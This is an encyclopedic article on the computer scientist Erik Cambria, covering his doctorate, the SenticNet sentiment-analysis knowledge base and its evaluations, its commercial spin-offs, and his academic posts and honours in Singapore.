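# Erik Cambria: career, SenticNet and views on trustworthy AI

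## Education in Genoa and the doctorate at Stirling, 2005–2011

Erik Cambria is a computer scientist who trained in Italy and Scotland and is now a professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He works on detecting opinions and emotions in text. He founded a company in this field, SenticNet, which shares its name with a public knowledge base he began as a doctoral student. According to the biography attached to his invited talk *7 Pillars for the Future of AI* (2024), he is a fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering society, and has been included in Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers. Since his thesis, he has argued that a program should judge text using explicit knowledge that people can inspect, while most of his field has moved towards systems that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of data.

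### Basic terms

Sentiment analysis, or opinion mining, is the automatic detection of opinions and emotions in text. One of its most common tasks is to find the polarity of a word, phrase or text, meaning whether it expresses something positive or negative. The phone review "The battery lasted until lunch" is negative, although none of its words is. Readers understand this through common-sense knowledge, which consists of facts so obvious that people rarely state them. Here, the facts are that people want to use a phone all day and that lunch comes well before the day is over. ConceptNet is a network of such facts, built from statements that volunteers gave to a project at the MIT Media Lab. Cambria's doctoral thesis, *Application of Common Sense Computing* (2011), gives some of its entries, such as that a dog can guard a house and that an iPhone is a kind of telephone.

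Symbolic AI would handle the review with explicit concepts and rules, such as a rule that a battery which runs out before evening is bad. Subsymbolic AI, which includes neural networks, would learn numerical patterns from thousands of rated reviews. It might learn that "until lunch" tends to appear in one-star reviews, without storing any fact about batteries. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two. For instance, it could use a neural network to find the battery and the time in the sentence, then apply a rule to evaluate them.

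### From Genoa to an industrial studentship

Cambria took a bachelor's degree in 2005 and a master's in 2008 at the University of Genoa, with honours in electronic engineering, according to the biography for his keynote *Sentic Computing* (Cambria, 2013). He then moved to Scotland for a doctorate at the University of Stirling. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of UK research, and the doctorate's industrial partner, the software firm Sitekit Solutions, jointly funded the studentship. It ran from 2009 to 2012, according to the university's *Sentic Computing*, a case study it submitted to the UK's national assessment of research.

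Amir Hussain, the principal supervisor, headed a cognitive signal and image processing laboratory at Stirling. Cambria thanks him for guidance at every step and for funding visits to the project's partners. Catherine Havasi of the MIT Media Lab provided the common-sense data and the tools for working with it. She had co-written the papers on the third version of ConceptNet and on AnalogySpace, a mathematical method for drawing analogies from a network like ConceptNet, and the thesis builds on both. Chris Eckl, the industrial supervisor, was research director at Sitekit Labs, the firm's research branch in Portree on the Isle of Skye.

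The original plan suited Sitekit, which made content management systems. The partners would combine the volunteers' common-sense statements with any given set of categories to build software that sorts documents automatically. Soon after the project began, they agreed to work on opinion mining instead. In a later interview with OpenGov Asia, Cambria traced the idea to the Media Lab in 2009, where he saw the large common-sense knowledge base and thought, "why don't we use it for sentiment analysis".

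### The approaches the thesis criticises

Cambria sorts the existing methods into three groups. The background chapter mentions a fourth, hand-crafted models, but does not discuss it. Keyword spotting looks for emotion words such as "happy" or "afraid". It handles negation badly, as in "today wasn't a happy day at all", and it finds nothing in a message from someone whose husband has filed for divorce and wants custody of the children, because the message contains no emotion word.

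Lexical affinity also gives ordinary words a probability of signalling an emotion. It might give "accident" a 75% chance of being negative. The method still works word by word, so it can misclassify both "I avoided an accident" and "I met my girlfriend by accident". The probabilities are also biased toward the kind of text they came from, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

Statistical methods train a learning algorithm on a large body of labelled text. The algorithm uses punctuation and word combinations as well as emotion words, but most of these features predict little individually. Cambria concludes that such classifiers need a page or a paragraph of text and do poorly on single sentences. That was a fair description of the systems he cites, most of them from the decade before 2011, but it does not apply to today's language models.

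### How the engine works

Cambria instead proposed looking up concepts, often multi-word phrases, in a store of common-sense knowledge. He called the approach sentic computing, after the Latin *sentire*, the root of "sentiment", and *sensus*, which can mean both feeling and common sense.

The engine needs two knowledge bases. ConceptNet links things to each other but often lacks links between things that arouse the same feeling, so Cambria merged it with WordNet-Affect, a collection of English words with emotion labels. The merged network, AffectNet, can take the form of a large matrix *A*, with a row for each concept, a column for each feature (such as "is a kind of liquid") and numbers that express how reliable each statement is. A standard technique, truncated singular value decomposition, then compresses the matrix:

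*A* ≈ *U*ₖ *Σ*ₖ *V*ₖᵀ

The right-hand side keeps only the *k* strongest patterns in the data, and no other matrix of rank *k* is closer to *A* in the least-squares sense. Each concept becomes a point with *k* coordinates, and concepts with similar features lie in similar directions. "Birthday party" is close to "beautiful day", and "be laid off" lies in nearly the opposite direction. Cambria tried values of *k* from 1 to 250 and found little gain in accuracy beyond 100, though he uses 50 when describing the next step.

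That next step groups the points by emotion. Cambria's emotion model, the Hourglass of Emotions, has four dimensions: Pleasantness, Attention, Sensitivity and Aptitude. Each has six levels with a name. Pleasantness, for example, runs from ecstasy through joy, serenity, pensiveness and sadness to grief. A concept receives a value on all four, and two formulas that Cambria gives for a later application together imply how these values yield a polarity:

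polarity = (Pleasantness + |Attention| − |Sensitivity| + Aptitude) / 3

The vertical bars remove the sign. Sensitivity runs from rage to terror, so both of its ends lower the score.

The second knowledge base, Isanette, serves to recognise topics. It holds statements of the form "X is a Y", and the engine spreads a signal through them from a few starting concepts. If *C* is the matrix of links between concepts, the spread follows the series

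*e*^*C* = 1 + *C* + *C*²/2! + *C*³/3! + …

in which *C*² stands for chains of two links, *C*³ for chains of three, and the growing divisors make long chains count for less. Concepts that many short paths connect to "electronics" therefore score high for that topic.

With these in place, the engine processes a text in four stages:

1. A pre-processing module notes emoticons, capitals, exclamations and negations, reduces words to their base forms and cuts the text into clauses.
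2. A parser extracts the concepts in each clause. It finds "buy christmas present" even when other words stand in between.
3. The Isanette module assigns topics to the concepts.
4. The AffectiveSpace module, named after the compressed emotion space, assigns emotions and a polarity.

Cambria gives the example of a tweet about the iPhone 4 whose writer loves the phone, has heard better speakers, is on cloud nine about the touchscreen and likes the camera. The engine scores each one separately: +0.71 for the phone, −0.34 for the speaker (with the emotion "annoyance"), +0.82 for the touchscreen and +0.56 for the camera. It scores the touchscreen as positive even though "cloud nine" contains no emotion word. A single score for the whole tweet would have hidden the complaint about the speaker.

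### The tests

In his main evaluation, Cambria kept his engine fixed and changed the knowledge base inside it. The competing knowledge bases were WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton; ConceptNet on its own; and Probase, a very large collection of "X is a Y" facts that Microsoft extracted from web pages. He explains that he did not compare the complete engine with rival engines because the field had few test sets and no accepted benchmark, and because most rivals used keywords and scored whole documents or paragraphs.

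He used three sets of texts. The first held 3,000 tweets, with hashtags as topic labels. The second held 5,000 posts from the blogging site LiveJournal, where writers can tag their own mood. The third held 2,000 comments by patients of the UK's National Health Service from the feedback site PatientOpinion, labelled by hand for topic and polarity. In spot checks, 91% of the hashtags were accurate (the introduction to the thesis gives 89%), as were 89% of the mood tags and the labels on all 50 patient comments he examined.

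The table gives unweighted averages over the categories in each test, calculated from Cambria's figures, with the lowest and highest category scores in brackets. Precision is the share of the engine's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the engine finds, and the F-measure combines precision and recall.

| Test | WordNet | ConceptNet | Probase | Cambria's knowledge base |
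|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, topics (precision, %) | 29.2 (13.3–38.4) | 49.3 (22.9–65.1) | 80.7 (74.8–89.1) | Isanette: 80.8 (77.1–86.4) |
| LiveJournal, moods (F-measure, %) | 37.1 (27.2–47.1) | 46.4 (39.3–55.7) | 23.0 (12.8–33.9) | AffectNet: 73.0 (68.2–79.4) |
| PatientOpinion, topics and polarity (F-measure, %) | 40.1 (32.5–47.8) | 47.5 (37.5–51.4) | 47.2 (40.8–56.6) | Both together: 79.1 (73.8–82.4) |

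On Twitter, Isanette and Probase tie, with each winning three of the six categories, and Cambria accepts that common sense plays no key role in this kind of task. In the mood test, the score rises from 46.4 with ConceptNet to 73.0 with AffectNet. ConceptNet is one of AffectNet's two ingredients, so the rise is roughly what the emotion labels he added contributed. Probase does badly in this test because it is a collection of "X is a Y" facts, which puts joy, surprise and anger close together because they are all emotions.

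The mood scores may be inflated, because Cambria chose the number of dimensions in his emotion space using a benchmark he drew from 5,000 LiveJournal posts, apparently the same posts he used for the test.

Later in the thesis, in the chapter on applications, Cambria tested the engine on ten LiveJournal moods and compared the results for two of them with the three older approaches. For happy posts the engine reached an F-measure of 82.3%, against 69.8% for statistical methods, 63.5% for lexical affinity and 53.2% for keyword spotting. For sad posts the figures, in the same order, were 74.5%, 62.6%, 58.4% and 51.3%. The engine did best on these two moods and scored 59.0% on "enraged". Cambria does not name the systems used as baselines in that passage, so the margin of about 12 points over statistical methods is weak evidence for a general advantage.

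### The limitations Cambria admits

The engine can analyze only what its knowledge bases contain. Cambria writes that knowledge bases made by hand are too small and those built automatically are too noisy. Given a sentence about buying Christmas bells for one's mother, his parser similarly fails to detect that the bells are a present and uses the separate words instead.

The compression technique takes a lot of computing time and storage, which mattered because both knowledge bases kept growing. The engine also represents concepts only by their typical features, so it associates a book with newspapers and magazines but has trouble with one used as a doorstop. It doesn't represent time, and it treats each clause independently, which makes it harder to analyse text that compares two products or refers back with a pronoun.

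Cambria also concedes that the axes of AffectiveSpace are hard to understand, because each one mixes all the original features. At the end of the thesis, he complains that some of the most effective machine-learning algorithms "produce no human understandable results". Much the same complaint applies to AffectiveSpace, the compressed space that the engine uses to assign emotions, although a person can read AffectNet entry by entry.

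### Research stays in India, China and the United States

Cambria spent part of his doctorate working with HP Labs India in Bangalore. The University of Stirling dates this work to June–October 2010, but elsewhere in the same case study it describes a six-month visit. The projects there included Sentic Album, a manager for personal photos, and a filter for abusive posts, which he developed with Praphul Chandra of HP Labs. In a test on 500 tweets, the filter reached 82.5% precision and 75.1% recall.

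From February to July 2011 he worked on Probase at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. This work led to *Isanette* (Cambria, Song and colleagues, 2011), which he wrote with two Microsoft researchers and Hussain. They wanted to combine common knowledge, which people write down, with common sense, which they mostly leave out. For example, it is common knowledge that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals, and common sense that cats can hunt mice. The team started from about 23 million "X is a Y" statements in Probase, added similar statements from ConceptNet and removed every entry with few connections. That left a matrix of 340,000 instances by 200,000 concepts. The paper already lists Cambria at the National University of Singapore, his first post in Singapore.

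He also visited the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, under a research programme between China and Scotland, and went to the MIT Media Lab several times. Cambria thanks his hosts at both but does not date the visits, which took place before December 2011.

### Where the short biographies differ

Later biographies differ from this record on three points, the first of which is MIT's part in the degree. According to *Erik Cambria*, his Nanyang Technological University staff profile, he earned the PhD through a "joint programme" between Stirling and the MIT Media Lab. His 2024 biography uses nearly the same words. However, the title page of his thesis names only Stirling as the university to which he submitted it for the degree. MIT supplied a supervisor, data and tools, so the research was joint, but the doctorate was not. His 2013 biography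 more accurately described a research project "born from the collaboration" of Stirling, the Media Lab and Sitekit.

The 2024 biography also places his time at Microsoft and HP after the PhD, but both stays ended before he submitted his thesis, in which he thanks the two hosts for internships. The NTU profile correctly says that he worked at both companies before joining the university, but its wording suggests ordinary jobs rather than internships.

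Sources also differ on the year of the doctorate. Cambria gave 2011 in his 2013 biography, but the notice for *Sentic Computing*, a later University of Rhode Island talk, gives 2012. The thesis itself is from 2011. Its title page is dated December of that year, and Stirling's repository entry gives 16 December. The studentship ran into 2012, and a graduation ceremony that year would explain the later date, but this is a guess.

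## SenticNet: how it works and how it became a company

SenticNet, the public knowledge base, assigns a polarity to hundreds of thousands of words and phrases. Cambria says it began in 2009 with common-sense statements collected by the MIT Media Lab. Volunteers on the lab's website answered questions such as what a bed is for. According to OpenGov Asia, an answer entered the network only if volunteers gave it more than a few times.

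### From 6,000 concepts to 400,000

SenticNet was first released in 2010. *SenticNet* (Cambria, Speer and colleagues, 2010) describes how it inferred polarity by dimensionality reduction, the same kind of compression that Cambria used in his thesis. *Ten Years of Sentic Computing* (Susanto, Cambria and colleagues, 2021) prints part of a table used as input. "Win lottery" scores 0.991 for the feature "causes joy", "cupcake" scores 0.910 and "rotten fish" scores 0. After compression, the most important axis roughly measures how positive a concept is, so a concept can get a polarity from the features it shares with others, even if no volunteer ever linked it to an emotion.

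socius-org's *SenticNet*, a guide from a separate software project, reports an early test on 2,000 patient opinions. In finding the positive ones, the first SenticNet reached an F-measure of 67%, against 49% for SentiWordNet, an older lexicon that had no score for phrases such as "accomplish goal".

The table shows the main changes in method since then. The concept counts for versions 1 to 6 come from Susanto and colleagues, those for version 7 from socius-org, and those for version 8 from *SenticNet 8* (Cambria, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

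| Version | Year | Concepts | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenticNet 1 | 2010 | almost 6,000 | Polarity from dimensionality reduction |
| SenticNet 3 | 2014 | 30,000 | Signals spreading through a larger network |
| SenticNet 5 | 2018 | 100,000 | Neural networks group concepts under general terms |
| SenticNet 6 | 2020 | 200,000 | A newer language model, plus hand-written logical definitions |
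| SenticNet 7 | 2022 | 300,000 | An extra step that separates words by emotion |
| SenticNet 8 | 2024 | 400,000 | A neural classifier makes the final prediction |

*SenticNet 3* (Cambria, Olsher and Rajagopal, 2014) dropped the compression. It merged ConceptNet with several other knowledge bases into a network of about 2.7 million nodes and let "energy" flow through the network. Each packet of energy had a strength, a positive or negative sign and a record of the links it had crossed. The team kept the 30,000 concepts with the strongest links to emotions. Many were phrases such as "long queue" and "low price", in which the adjective is neither positive nor negative on its own. The paper describes the result as more opaque than an ordinary symbolic system but less opaque than a neural network.

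Longer lists could not cover the endless ways people can phrase the same thing. SenticNet 4 therefore introduced primitives, general concepts that each stand for a group of similar expressions. In SenticNet 5, for example, "munch toast" and "slurp noodles" both fall under EAT FOOD, and a neural network finds such groups automatically. Later versions kept the primitives but changed the networks. In December 2025, SenticNet 8 was the newest version on the list of key publications on SenticNet's website.

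### How "bought" becomes BUY

Suppose one customer writes "bought an iPhone" and another writes "purchasing a Samsung Galaxy". The current design handles both in three steps:

1. A parser reduces the verbs to their base forms, or lemmas, "buy" and "purchase".
2. The system replaces both lemmas with the primitive BUY. In his slides for *Explainable AI for Stress and Depression Detection in the Cyberspace and Beyond*, Cambria (2024) also generalises the products, so that both phrases become BUY(PHONE).
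3. A definition breaks BUY down into simpler actions.

Cambria, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SenticNet 6*, give the definitions for the third step:

BUY(*x*) = GET(*x*) ∧ GIVE($)

GET(*x*) = ¬HAVE(*x*) → HAVE(*x*)

The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow stands for a change over time. To buy something is to get it and give money, and to get it is to go from not having it to having it. HAVE is a superprimitive, one of the system's most basic states and actions. The SenticNet 8 paper adds the seller. Before the sale, the buyer has the money and the seller has the phone. Afterwards, the buyer has the phone and the seller has the money.

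The second step depends on groups of words that a neural network found beforehand. Cambria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SenticNet 7*, used XLNet, a language model from 2019. They took a word *p* out of a sentence, leaving the context *c*, and scored every possible replacement *w*:

score(*w*) = cos(*w*, *p*) · cos(*w*, *c*) · cos(XLNet(*c*, *w*), XLNet(*c*, *p*))

Each cosine measures how close two vectors are in direction. A good replacement must resemble the original word, fit the rest of the sentence and barely change the sentence's meaning.

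This method can put opposites in the same group, because "he accepted the job" and "he rejected the job" are equally natural. To separate them, the team added a step comparing how words connect to 24 emotions in ConceptNet. The team then named each group after its most representative word and paired opposite groups, such as ACCEPT and REJECT.

### From a primitive to a polarity

SenticNet's definition of BUY represents the meaning of a purchase without marking it as good or bad. In SenticNet 6, the team usually reserved logical definitions of this kind for superprimitives and neutral primitives. A neutral definition suits BUY because a purchase can be a bargain or a mistake, so the polarity has to come from the rest of the sentence.

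In "Roberta murdered Elmo", an example from the SenticNet 7 paper, the system derives a polarity from a chain of definitions. MURDER means KILL(PERSON), KILL means DEACTIVATE(LIFE), and DEACTIVATE means TERMINATE(PROCESS). TERMINATE is a superprimitive for going from existing to not existing. The system links it to fear and anger towards the person who acts and sadness for the person affected. All three emotions are negative in the Hourglass of Emotions, Cambria's emotion model, so the sentence is negative. The system stores the result with MURDER for speed, but a user can still view the full chain of definitions.

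SenticNet 6 also combines verbs with nouns, turning "diminish suffering" and "lessen agony" into DECREASE(PAIN), which is positive. A program that only counts words with negative associations classifies both phrases as negative, because they contain no other words.

The team assigned emotions to opposites such as CLEAN and DIRTY by tracing a path between them through AffectiveSpace, the compressed emotion space, and taking the 20 concepts nearest each end. "Spotless" and "immaculate" lie near CLEAN, while "filthy" and "soiled" lie near DIRTY. The team then labeled each set with the emotion closest to it on average, which was pleasantness for CLEAN and disgust for DIRTY.

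### The "but" rule

Cambria's group uses sentic patterns, which are rules for how polarity passes through the grammar of a sentence. When a sentence contains "but", the part after it determines the overall polarity, so "expensive but nice" is a positive description of a phone and "nice but expensive" is a negative one. Susanto and colleagues explain that a customer who writes the first seems willing to pay the price, while one who writes the second is complaining about it.

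The rules also work together in sentences such as "The car is very old but rather not expensive". Most lexicons list both "old" and "expensive" as negative. The negation reverses "expensive", and "but" gives priority to the clause after it, so the result is positive. A user can check each step by hand. The "but" rule is only a generalisation, since someone who calls a phone "nice but expensive" may still recommend it.

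### The team's own tests

The tests of SenticNet 6 and 7 are now mainly of historical interest, because they compare SenticNet with other word lists. The team tested SenticNet 6 on five sets of tweets and one of movie reviews (SST), counting only positive and negative texts. They compared it with SenticNet 5 and 14 outside lexicons, and applied the same rules for negation and "but" to all of them. The last column, calculated from the paper's label counts, shows the score of a program that always gives the more common answer.

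| Test set | SenticNet 6 (%) | SenticNet 5 (%) | Best outside lexicon (%) | Always the more common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 75.4 | 53.6 | Sentiment140: 55.8 | 51.2 |
| STS | 83.8 | 55.7 | Sentiment140: 67.7 | 68.9 |
| SemEval-2013 | 81.8 | 68.2 | VADER: 50.4 | 71.0 |
| SemEval-2015 | 80.2 | 56.0 | Sentiment140: 50.9 | 70.7 |
| SemEval-2016 | 82.2 | 70.8 | SentiWordNet: 49.6 | 79.0 |
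| Sanders | 77.6 | 48.4 | Sentiment140: 65.0 | 53.4 |

SenticNet 6 beat every rival by a wide margin, which Cambria and colleagues credit mostly to the size of their knowledge base. Most of the rivals' errors came from missing entries. On SemEval-2016, where 79% of the tweets are positive, SenticNet 6 scored only about three points higher than a program that always answers "positive". Most of its own errors involved sarcasm or informal spelling.

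The comparison also left out trained neural networks. In the same paper, the team cites one from 2013 that reached 85% on movie reviews, about ten points above SenticNet 6's score on SST. The two figures may not come from exactly the same test, but they suggest that the best lexicon was still behind the best classifiers.

The SenticNet 7 test used the same method to compare the lexicon with 20 others on ten datasets. According to socius-org, SenticNet 7 was the most accurate, with scores from 77.04% to 90.08%.

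SenticNet 8 was the first version the team tested against language models. It classified 88.8% of 359 tweets correctly, compared with 85.5% for ChatGPT and 85.1% for RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019. Its lead over ChatGPT was about 12 tweets, which could be chance. The comparison was also uneven, because SenticNet 8 had about 1.4 million labelled tweets to learn from, while ChatGPT was given only a question. The team asked ChatGPT for a guess that "does not have to be correct" and offered "neutral" as an answer, although every tweet in the test was positive or negative.

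In a second task, the systems had to detect suicidal thoughts in 496 Reddit posts. SenticNet 8 scored 99.3%, RoBERTa 97.4% and ChatGPT 92.7%. Posts were labelled suicidal if they came from forums on suicide and depression, and non-suicidal if they came from a forum for teenagers. A system could therefore do well by recognising each forum's usual topics, without judging anyone's risk.

The third task was to predict five personality traits from what people said in short videos. SenticNet 8 had the highest accuracy on four traits, and RoBERTa had the highest on extraversion. But the figures for SenticNet 8 contradict each other. For conscientiousness, the paper gives an accuracy of 66.0% and an average recall of 79.9% over the two classes. With 286 people in one class and 223 in the other, these cannot differ by more than about six points. The figures for the other four traits are also impossible,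 so the personality results should not count as evidence until someone corrects them.

### What independent evidence shows

*SentiBench* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2016) compared 24 sentiment methods on 18 datasets. SenticNet was not among the best methods overall, even at telling positive texts from negative ones, the task it was built for. It was one of the four best on short reviews, but it scored low when methods also had to recognise neutral texts.

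One advantage of SenticNet was that it could classify nearly every text. On one dataset, it classified 98.5% of the texts, with an F-measure of 70.8% averaged over positive and negative texts. SentiStrength, a rival lexicon method, had an F-measure of 82.5% but classified only 30.4% of the texts. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that methods often do best on the data their own developers used for testing, which is a reason for caution about the high scores in the SenticNet papers.

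SentiBench came out before SenticNet 5, so it does not measure the newer design. The scores for versions 6 to 8 all come from the team that built them, and the only chatbot in the comparisons is a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier. These results are too limited to show that SenticNet is more accurate than the language models of late 2026. The stronger argument for using it today is that people can read and correct its entries.

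### What a user can inspect

In the SenticNet 7 paper, Cambria and colleagues call their framework reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and explainable, and give a reason for each. They repeat all of these claims except reproducibility in the SenticNet 8 paper. How well the claims hold depends on the version and the part of the system.

The team calls SenticNet **reproducible** because each reasoning step can be recorded and repeated. Looking up entries in a fixed list and applying fixed rules does give the same answer every time. But rebuilding the list could produce somewhat different groups of words, because the step that separates them by emotion uses a search with random numbers.

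SenticNet is interpretable in that a user can see that "purchase" belongs to BUY and can read the definition of BUY. But XLNet's vectors determined that grouping, and nobody can read them in the same way. People also wrote many of the definitions by hand. The SenticNet 6 paper concludes that this manual work "does not require evaluation", but a person can write a poor definition, and only a test would show how often that happens.

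SenticNet 8 relies more heavily on neural networks. One network picks out the words that matter most for the sentiment, another chooses a primitive to replace some of them, and a classifier then predicts the polarity of the rewritten sentence. A user can see which words the system replaced and with what, but not how the classifier reached its prediction.

The training adds a further complication. For each candidate primitive, the system calculates a weight:

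*θ* = *β* · *P*(correct)²

Here *P*(correct) is the probability that the classifier gives the right polarity after the replacement, and *β* is a constant. The higher the weight, the more the system learns to prefer that primitive. It can therefore favour a primitive that helps the classifier over one that is closer to the word's meaning.

SenticNet is described as **trustworthy** because each answer comes with a confidence score. Most classifiers can produce one, including a classifier built on RoBERTa, so this does not set SenticNet apart. The scores are useful only if answers with 90% confidence, for example, are right about 90% of the time. The SenticNet 8 tests measure accuracy and recall, but not whether the confidence scores are reliable in this way.

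To make its answers **explainable**, the system links each one to emotions and to the concepts in the text that convey them. For the murder sentence in SenticNet 7, these links explain the answer because the definitions produce it. In SenticNet 8, the classifier produces the answer, so the same kind of explanation may leave out what determined it.

### Early users, the company and finaXai

The most detailed claims about commercial use come from the case study that the University of Stirling submitted to the UK's research assessment. The university had an interest in showing a large impact, and most of its evidence comes from statements by partners and users.

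Zoral Labs, a firm that processes unstructured data, used Stirling's engine in its product SENTRA. In the firm's own tests, SENTRA routinely reached accuracy above 85–90%, while most competing engines stayed below 70%. Stirling describes SENTRA's accuracy as equal to human performance or slightly better. The case study does not describe the texts or the rival systems, so readers cannot check the comparison from the case study alone.

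Patient Opinion, the health feedback site whose comments Cambria used in his thesis, adopted a method for sorting new comments automatically. Its chief executive said the method had "greatly affected" the company's growth. HP Labs India used parts of Sentic Album, the photo manager Cambria had worked on there. Stirling counts this as commercial adoption, but the HP researcher it quotes mentions only applications designed at the lab. A developer at the review site Trustpilot, who had attended a tutorial by Cambria in 2013, said the firm used SenticNet, among other means, to improve its technology.

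Several of the other witnesses were close to the project. Sitekit, which offered its customers a social media tool built on the research, had co-funded the doctorate. The chief executive of Abies, a health firm that used a patient questionnaire from the project, had written a paper with Cambria. The statements are good evidence that these organisations tried the tools and liked them. They provide little evidence of the tools' accuracy, and all date from 2013 or earlier.

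These organisations used research tools from Stirling, many of them free to download, so they were not necessarily customers of a company called SenticNet. SenticNet is also the name of Cambria's research team in Singapore. The projects OpenGov Asia describes under that name are research collaborations, such as financial forecasting with a professor at MIT's business school and a study of public opinion on nuclear energy in Southeast Asia.

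Cambria presented "SenticNet for Business", which had its own website, in *Symbolic and Subsymbolic AI for Sentiment Analysis*, a talk at an industry summit in Singapore. His slides from May 2024 list that site and finaXai under the heading "Spinoffs", but give no customers, revenue or founding dates for either. The name finaXai suggests explainable AI for finance. Cambria's group was already working in that field and had published FinSenticNet, a sentiment lexicon for financial texts, in 2023.

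## The academic career in Singapore: posts, editing and honours

Cambria has worked at universities in Singapore since 2011 and developed most versions of SenticNet there. His biographies list his posts and honours but leave out many dates. Most of the missing dates come from his university's notices and from the organisations that gave the awards.

### From Temasek Laboratories to a full professorship

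| Post | Institution | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Temasek Laboratories, National University of Singapore | 2011 to about 2014 |
| Assistant professor | NTU | From 2014 |
| Associate professor | NTU | By July 2019 |
| Provost's Chair | NTU | 2019 |
| Professor | NTU | Between January 2022 and November 2023 |
| Visiting professor | MIT Media Lab | Probably after 2023 |

The 2014 date comes from the University of Rhode Island notice for his talk there, which lists Temasek Laboratories, an institute for defence-related research, as his last employer before NTU. His next promotion is harder to date, but NTU's *Faculty Chair Professorships*, published in July 2019, already lists him as an associate professor. In March 2019, the university's president had announced 50 new named chairs, funded by gifts and matching endowment money. Cambria held one of these, the Provost's Chair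 in Computer Science and Engineering.

Cambria was an associate professor when NTU gave him this chair, one of its chairs for early- and mid-career staff, and he kept that rank for at least two and a half more years. Later biographies mention the chair next to the title of professor, but he received that title after the chair. NTU's *Associate Professor Erik Cambria, named IEEE Fellow* (2022), from January, and a biography that IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2022) printed in May both give his rank as associate professor. NTU's *Three SCSE Faculty named in the Highly Cited Researchers 2023 list* (2023), from November, calls him a professor. The promotion probably came after May 2022, unless the magazine used an old biography.

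His short biography in NTU's staff directory now describes him as Professor of Artificial Intelligence, holder of the Provost's Chair and visiting professor at the MIT Media Lab. The directory's separate list of appointments gives only the professorship, although it includes named chairs for several of his colleagues. NTU created the 2019 chairs for fixed terms, so his chair may have ended, or the list may be incomplete.

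The MIT title is missing from his 2023 speaker biography for the Singapore FinTech Festival, which suggests that he took it up later. NTU and his research group announce the title in identical words, so they are probably repeating one text. Cambria's work with Paul Pu Liang of the Media Lab is further evidence of the connection. Liang visited the group in 2025 and co-wrote a paper with Cambria that year on how well language models anticipate market developments.

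### The research group

Cambria's group, the Sentic Team, belongs to NTU's Computational Intelligence Lab. The group says on SenticNet's *Sentic Team* page that it has "a couple of postdocs and a dozen PhD students", plus interns, part-time researchers and visitors. It compares itself to a jazz band with no sheet music or maestro, in which members choose what to play. It considers postdoctoral candidates only if they have an h-index of at least 10, meaning at least ten papers with ten or more citations each.

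The same page lists 20 doctoral and three MPhil graduates from 2017 to 2025. It lists one of the best known, Soujanya Poria, as a 2020 PhD, but on a personal website Poria gives a doctorate at the University of Stirling from February 2014 to June 2017. Poria is the better authority, so the list seems to include at least one person who took the degree elsewhere. According to *Congratulations to Assistant Professor Soujanya Poria*, a notice from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, Poria won the 2024 IEEE early career award for work on conversation, sentiment and emotion. Cambria had won the same award some years before.

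Poria and Cambria also published MELD, a dataset of emotions in conversation, with four colleagues in 2019. It contains about 13,000 utterances from more than 1,400 dialogues in the television series *Friends*, with text, sound and video for each. Annotators gave every utterance a polarity and one of seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. The dialogues matter because a word such as "great" can express delight or annoyance, depending on the speaker's tone and what someone else has just said. The main drawback is that the speakers are actors performing comic scripts, so a system that does well on MELD may do worse on ordinary conversation.

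Yosephine Susanto, who completed her doctorate in 2022 and led the review *Ten Years of Sentic Computing*, later worked on SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. Cambria co-authored the 2025 paper on it. The team took two existing models, Llama and Gemma, trained them further on text in several languages and then taught them to follow instructions. The resulting models cover 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil, and anyone can download them. The paper has 30 authors, so it is weak evidence of what Cambria contributed.

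SEA-LION is also typical of the group's recent work. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists six papers by Cambria and his co-authors from the association's 2026 annual meeting, all of them on building or testing neural language models. In one, the team compared models of different sizes and found that the largest were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the text they were given, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words from it. Another, ResearchBench, uses papers from 12 disciplines to test whether models can find, combine and rank ideas for new hypotheses. Cambria has criticised statistical systems of this kind since his thesis, though studying them does not mean he thinks they are enough.

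### Editing journals

Much of Cambria's editorial work concerns affective computing, the study and building of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. SenticNet currently lists him as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* and of *Information Fusion*, which publishes methods for combining data from several sources, such as a speaker's words, voice and face. An associate editor typically finds reviewers for a submitted paper, weighs their reports and recommends whether to accept it, but the editor-in-chief makes the final decision.

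At *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Cambria instead edited the "department", or recurring themed section, on affective computing and sentiment analysis. A department editor usually invites or selects the section's articles, and so has more say over its direction than an associate editor has over a journal's. He already held this role when he gave the Rhode Island talk, in about 2017. An undated DeepAI biography that calls him a professor still lists the role, so he probably kept it until at least 2022. The group's current page doesn't mention it, but lists only examples of his journals, so he may still hold it.

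Older biographies include several more associate editorships. The Rhode Island notice lists *Knowledge-Based Systems*, *Artificial Intelligence Review*, *Cognitive Computation* and *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine*. A biography on the Brain Sciences website, from his time as an associate professor, adds *Neurocomputing*. The group's page mentions none of these, so they are best treated as past roles.

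### Honours from committees and the press

Cambria's first major honour came in 2018, when he was named one of AI's 10 to Watch, a list of young researchers that *IEEE Intelligent Systems* has published about every two years since 2006. The selection committee chose him for championing an approach to language that draws on linguistics, common-sense reasoning and affective computing as well as statistics. It judged candidates on reputation, impact, expert endorsement and diversity, according to IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Intelligent Systems Magazine's "AI's 10 To Watch" Honors Artificial Intelligence Leaders* (2018). Two others on the list, Bo An and Sinno Jialin Pan, received chairs at NTU's computing school alongside him in 2019.

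The magazine called for nominations in 2017 and required any doctorate to be no more than five years old, which fits the 2012 date for Cambria's degree better than 2011. The selection committee consisted of members of the magazine's editorial and advisory boards. Cambria was running one of the magazine's departments at about that time, so some of the people who chose him were probably fellow editors. That does not make the choice wrong, but it makes the honour less independent than one from a body he had no part in.

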